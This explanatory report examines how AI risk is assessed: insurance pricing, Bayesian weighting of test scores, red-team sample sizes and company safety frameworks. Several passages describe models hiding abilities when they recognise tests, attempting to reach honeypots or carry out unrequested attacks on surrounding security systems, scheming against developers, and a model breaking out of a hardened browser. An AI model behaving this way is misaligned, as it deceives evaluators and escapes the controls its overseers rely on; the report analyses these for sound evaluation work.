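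Catastrophe bonds would raise more money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes using them for extreme AI risks. The bonds pay high interest, but investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens. If investors demand 8 percentage points more than a safe loan would pay, they would break even if the chance of the disaster were about 7%. Investors usually want to do better than break even, so they probably think the real chance is lower, perhaps 4%. They can compare such figures for hurricanes with a long record of storms, but for AI they would have to rely on a risk model. If they all used the same model, the price would mostly reflect that model's estimate.

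Differences between insurance prices might be more informative than the prices themselves. If several insurers inspected two AI developers and all charged one twice as much as the other, that would be evidence about the developers' security and monitoring, even if nobody knew the absolute risk.

Government support would make insurance prices less informative about the largest losses. One speaker quoted by Carrier Management (2026) thinks even ordinary cyber risk needs a government backstop, because the industry can't afford the worst cases. If the government pays most of the losses above a threshold, as it does for terrorism, insurers have much less reason to estimate those losses carefully.

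## How much weight evaluations can bear

A developer deciding whether to release an AI model has no record of claims to learn from, as a car insurer does, and relies mostly on test scores. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far a score should change an estimate of risk. The change depends on how much more likely the score would be if the model adds serious risk than if it doesn't:

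$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{risky})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{harmless})}$$

Statisticians call this fraction the likelihood ratio. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model adds serious risk, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The test is a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions that 95% of risky models and 60% of harmless ones would pass.

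- If the model passes, the odds become 0.25 × 0.95 ÷ 0.60 = 0.40, a probability of 28%.
- If the model fails, the odds become 0.25 × 0.05 ÷ 0.40 = 0.03, a probability of 3%.

The low score changes the estimate much more than the high one because nearly every risky model has the tested ability, and so do many harmless models. With a harder test, a pass changes the estimate more than a fail. If only 30% of risky models and 1% of harmless ones could pass, a pass would raise the estimate from 20% to 88%, while a fail would lower it only to 15%.

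Nobody can look up these pass rates, because there is no collection of models known to be risky or harmless. Outside reviewers ran into this problem when they examined Google DeepMind's argument that its models lack the abilities needed for scheming, which means secretly working against their developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends weighing evidence with measures such as likelihood ratios if time permits, but gives no point estimates in the main text because the reviewers considered the necessary probabilities too subjective and the pieces of evidence too dependent on each other. Dependence matters because two tests of the same skill can be mistaken for separate evidence. If every model that passed the first test in the example was bound to pass the second, the second pass would add no information, yet counting it as new evidence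 would raise the estimate from 28% to 39%.

### When no failures is good news

Some tests put many harmful requests to a model and count the harmful answers. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies Bayes' rule to a test with 520 requests, the size of the public set AdvBench. Kaur compares a risky model with an acceptable one that gives harmful answers half as often. The table gives the results as probabilities, again starting from 20%.

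| Rate of harmful answers (risky / acceptable) | Estimate after no harmful answers | Estimate after one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% / 0.5% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 0.1% / 0.05% | 16% | 28% |
| 0.01% / 0.005% | 19.6% | 33% |

In the first row, even a result of one harmful answer is reassuring, because a risky model would have given about five. In the last row, a result of no harmful answers gives the assessor almost no information, because a risky model would probably also have given none. Reducing the odds tenfold takes 458 requests at the rates in the first row, and would take about 460,000 if both rates were a thousand times lower.

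Skilled testers can get much more evidence from each attempt. Suppose a team would get past a risky model's safeguards 90% of the time and an acceptable model's 10% of the time. One failed attempt then lowers the estimated chance that the model is risky from 20% to 2.7%. Kaur calculates that a fixed set would need about 4,400 requests to provide as much evidence at the rates in the second row. If a second team succeeds 90% of the time against risky models and 85% of the time against acceptable ones, one failure lowers the estimate only to 14%. Both teams have the same success rate against risky models, so a developer that reports only this rate hides the difference between them.

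### How tests lose their value

The next table shows how five problems would change what passing or failing the troubleshooting test means. All the figures are illustrative.

| Problem | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 3% |
| Nearly every model passes (99% of risky, 95% of harmless) | 21% | 5% |
| The test measures a loosely related skill (70% of risky models pass, 60% of harmless) | 23% | 16% |
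| Testers don't bring out the ability in 30% of the models that have it | 28% | 13% |
| 30% of the risky models with the ability hide it | 22% | 17% |
| The developer runs the test ten times and reports the worst result | 96% | 9% |

(The last row assumes that the runs are independent.)

The first problem is saturation. Models hardly ever fail, though a failure would still be informative. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination (the model might have seen the answers in training), so it built a replacement from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. A set like this has to be rebuilt for each new generation of models, and with only 20 flaws, a single lucky success raises the score by five percentage points.

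A test can also measure something other than the danger it is meant to indicate. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument separated three questions: whether the tests capture the ability in question, whether the model did badly on them, and whether doing badly on them implies inability in real use. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the models did not reliably show the behaviours that the tests for situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) looked for. The wider claim that the models couldn't do such things after release also depends on whether failing the tests implies inability in real use.

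Two tests of the tendency to exceed instructions ranked GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in opposite orders. OpenAI gave both models its hardest hacking tasks and planted honeypots, tempting targets that reveal whether a model will attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, described earlier, Astra carried out unrequested attacks more than four times as often as Sol. The most likely explanation is that the tendency varies with the situation, in which case neither test describes either model in general.

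The third problem is under-elicitation, where testers don't get the best performance a model is capable of. A pass still means the same thing, but a fail is much less reassuring because a determined attacker might add tools or retrain the model and succeed where the testers failed. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the safety policies of 12 companies for SaferAI. Five scored zero for explaining how the company's testing methods would match what real attackers could do.

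Models that recognise tests are a worse problem, because the risky ones have more reason to hide an ability. If 37% of the risky models in the example did so, risky and harmless models would pass equally often, and the test could not tell them apart. Running more tests may not help, since a model that hides an ability once will probably do so every time. OpenAI would see Astra's clean record with the honeypots if its safety training had worked, but also if Astra had become better at spotting honeypots.

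Readers can't detect selective reporting from the published score alone. Participants in a workshop organised by Jackson and colleagues worried about under-reporting and the lack of standard templates, which make results hard to compare between companies. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its tests, although its safety policy promised to share such results. A developer could make its low scores much more convincing by stating how many times it ran each test and publishing every result.

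### Triggers or inputs

Many developers use test results as triggers for safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level can't be released until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. The main argument for triggers is that a developer can measure a model's capabilities before release, but not any harm it might cause.

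Somebody still has to decide where to put the trigger, and this is a judgement about risk. Stelling and colleagues found that no company justified in advance why its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within its stated limits. Ten of the 12 policies had little or nothing on monitoring changes outside the company, such as attackers becoming more skilled, which could make an old trigger too high. Most triggers also use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. A rare exception is OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself, which includes achieving a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. Anthropic has no trigger for hacking. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic postponed the decision in its earlier policy and dropped the category in the February 2026 version,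 although it still runs the tests.

SaferAI and the workshop participants would use scores as one input to a risk model, alongside incident records and expert judgement. Several SaferAI staff co-wrote the workshop paper, so these opinions are not independent. Jackson and colleagues write that test data are most useful for showing whether a capability exists, and much less useful for showing how likely or harmful its use would be. Workshop participants broadly agreed that tests should be designed for particular risk scenarios.

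A defender of triggers can answer that the other inputs may be worse than the scores. The workshop paper itself says that nobody has a principled way to combine the three kinds of evidence. Experts also struggle to give informed estimates without test results or incidents to start from, so their judgement partly depends on the same scores. Anterola and colleagues translated company thresholds for hacking into expected harm, but had to make their own illustrative assumptions about the number of attacks and their success rates. When they tried to do the same for biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number.

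Koessler's team recommends, as a compromise, setting the trigger from an estimate of expected harm. This approach would therefore work only as well as the estimate of how much a model with a given score would help an attacker.

### A reassuring review and what came after

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) argued that the scientific evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. It listed four studies of whether chatbots help people plan an attack. One found that chatbots could help students but didn't compare chatbots with the internet. RAND's study, with 45 participants, and OpenAI's, with 100, made that comparison and found no statistically significant gain. Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" but not how many people took part. The paper also argued that information is only an early step, since an attacker still needs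 equipment, materials and laboratory skill. It recommended studying the whole chain from intention to release.

Later results weaken the first argument more than the second. AI's success on the virology test and the large gains novices made on computer-based tasks make it much harder to argue that chatbots add little to a search engine for planning and problem-solving. But the null result of the laboratory trial is roughly what someone who stressed physical skill would have expected.

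The 2024 review was a reasonable account of models such as GPT-4, but its conclusion soon became outdated. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), a participant at a June 2025 roundtable pointed out that research then shaping policy had appeared in 2024 and tested models created in 2022. The federation warns against overconfidence in either direction, because impressive answers may not lead to real-world ability and today's bottlenecks may not last. A null result should therefore be reported with its date and the name of the model, and given less weight as newer models appear.

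### Reading the literature instead

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed that governments review the scientific literature and consult experts before turning to tests. Its paper by Smith, Rose and colleagues, *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, covers only specialised tools, such as programs that design proteins. These tools differ so much that a test for one may be meaningless for another. It is also hard to choose which to test. Regulators can look for powerful chatbots by the amount of computing used to train them, but AlphaFold 2, a leading program for predicting protein structures, needed only about 3 × 10²¹ operations, far fewer than a leading chatbot. Building a test can itself be dangerous if it involves working out how to complete a step in making a weapon.

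A literature review takes few enough resources to be used for many tools, and it could give an assessor a prior probability to start from. But it depends on studies that other people have finished, so the three-year lag described at the roundtable would affect it even more than a new test. Smith and colleagues allow for this by recommending tests of high-risk groups of tools when the literature is inconclusive. They also call evaluations an important part of assessing the most advanced general-purpose models, so their argument doesn't support ending tests of chatbots.

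### Acting on what nobody can rule out

Some developers add safeguards before they know that a model is dangerous. Whether this is justified depends on how the cost of the safeguards compares with the harm they are expected to prevent. Suppose a risky model would add $2 billion of harm a year and safeguards would prevent all of it. If the model passes the troubleshooting test, the expected harm is 28% of $2 billion, or about $560 million a year. If it fails, the expected harm is 3%, or about $60 million. Safeguards that cost $20 million a year are worth adding whatever the result, and safeguards that cost $1 billion a year are not worth adding even after a pass. The score should change the decision only if the safeguards cost between about $60 million and $560 million a year.

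Critics can reply that almost no test rules anything out, so a developer following this rule would restrict every model. "Cannot rule out" covers both a 3% chance and a 60% chance, and developers need to distinguish between them when deciding on expensive safeguards. Safeguards also burden honest users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%.

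OpenAI took the cautious approach with Astra. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks for them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The announcement cited internal tests and expert assessments but gave no score or probability. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

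Twenty-five days later, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The strongest evidence came from experts who watched the model break out of a hardened browser and take control of a hardened operating system through previously unknown flaws. This resembles the hard test described earlier, because a model without dangerous hacking ability would almost never succeed. It shows that the ability exists, but a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems, so OpenAI still had to use judgement. The caution in August looks justified, since waiting for proof would have left Astra under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

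### Which decisions used a number

Anthropic's decision to add stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 involved a numerical limit. In a trial on planning how to obtain biological weapons, people who used the model scored 2.53 times as high as people without it. Anthropic had said that a fivefold gain would mean significant risk. It considered the result acceptable but could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for helping novices. The trial was also badly suited to the limit because people without the model scored 25%. If the scale ended at 100%, even perfect plans would have shown only a fourfold gain.

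In June 2026, Anthropic said that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. The two statements are compatible, because a well-resourced group may get a lot of help with known weapons and still be unable to make a new one. But readers can't tell from them how much harm Anthropic would accept below the threshold.

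The table shows what role numbers played in four decisions.

| Decision | Published number | What settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds safeguards to Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 2.53-fold gain, with a fivefold limit | Doubt that remained although the result was below the limit |
| OpenAI can't rule out that Astra is Critical (August 2026) | None | Preliminary tests and expert assessments |
| OpenAI rates Astra Critical (September 2026) | 100% on ExploitBench | A threshold in words, and mainly the experts' findings |
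| OpenAI judges Astra's safeguards sufficient (September 2026) | Refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for Sol | Judgement, with no published minimum rate |

None of the four decisions rested on a published estimate of expected harm. A number would have been easiest to use in the last one. The share of requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, but OpenAI did not say what share would have been too high. Stelling and colleagues found no policy that set such a limit, for example a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

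Their ratings suggest this is normal for the industry. They scored each policy on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. For risk modelling, Meta scored 41% and xAI 31%, while the others scored between 4% and 29%. xAI was the only company to publish a step-by-step risk model in its policy, covering biological and chemical weapons. No company stated the risk it would accept as a probability multiplied by a severity. A policy that matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve a good deal by copying each other.

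These ratings have validity problems of their own. The criteria come from SaferAI's idea of good risk management, and SaferAI helped to write the policy of G42, which came third. The ratings cover what companies promise in public, so a careless company that promises a lot scores higher than a careful one that publishes little. SaferAI and another rating project, AI Lab Watch, both gave Google DeepMind 20%, but SaferAI gave Meta 21% and AI Lab Watch gave it 5%. The ratings also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy that it replaced in February 2026, and OpenAI began rewriting its own that August.
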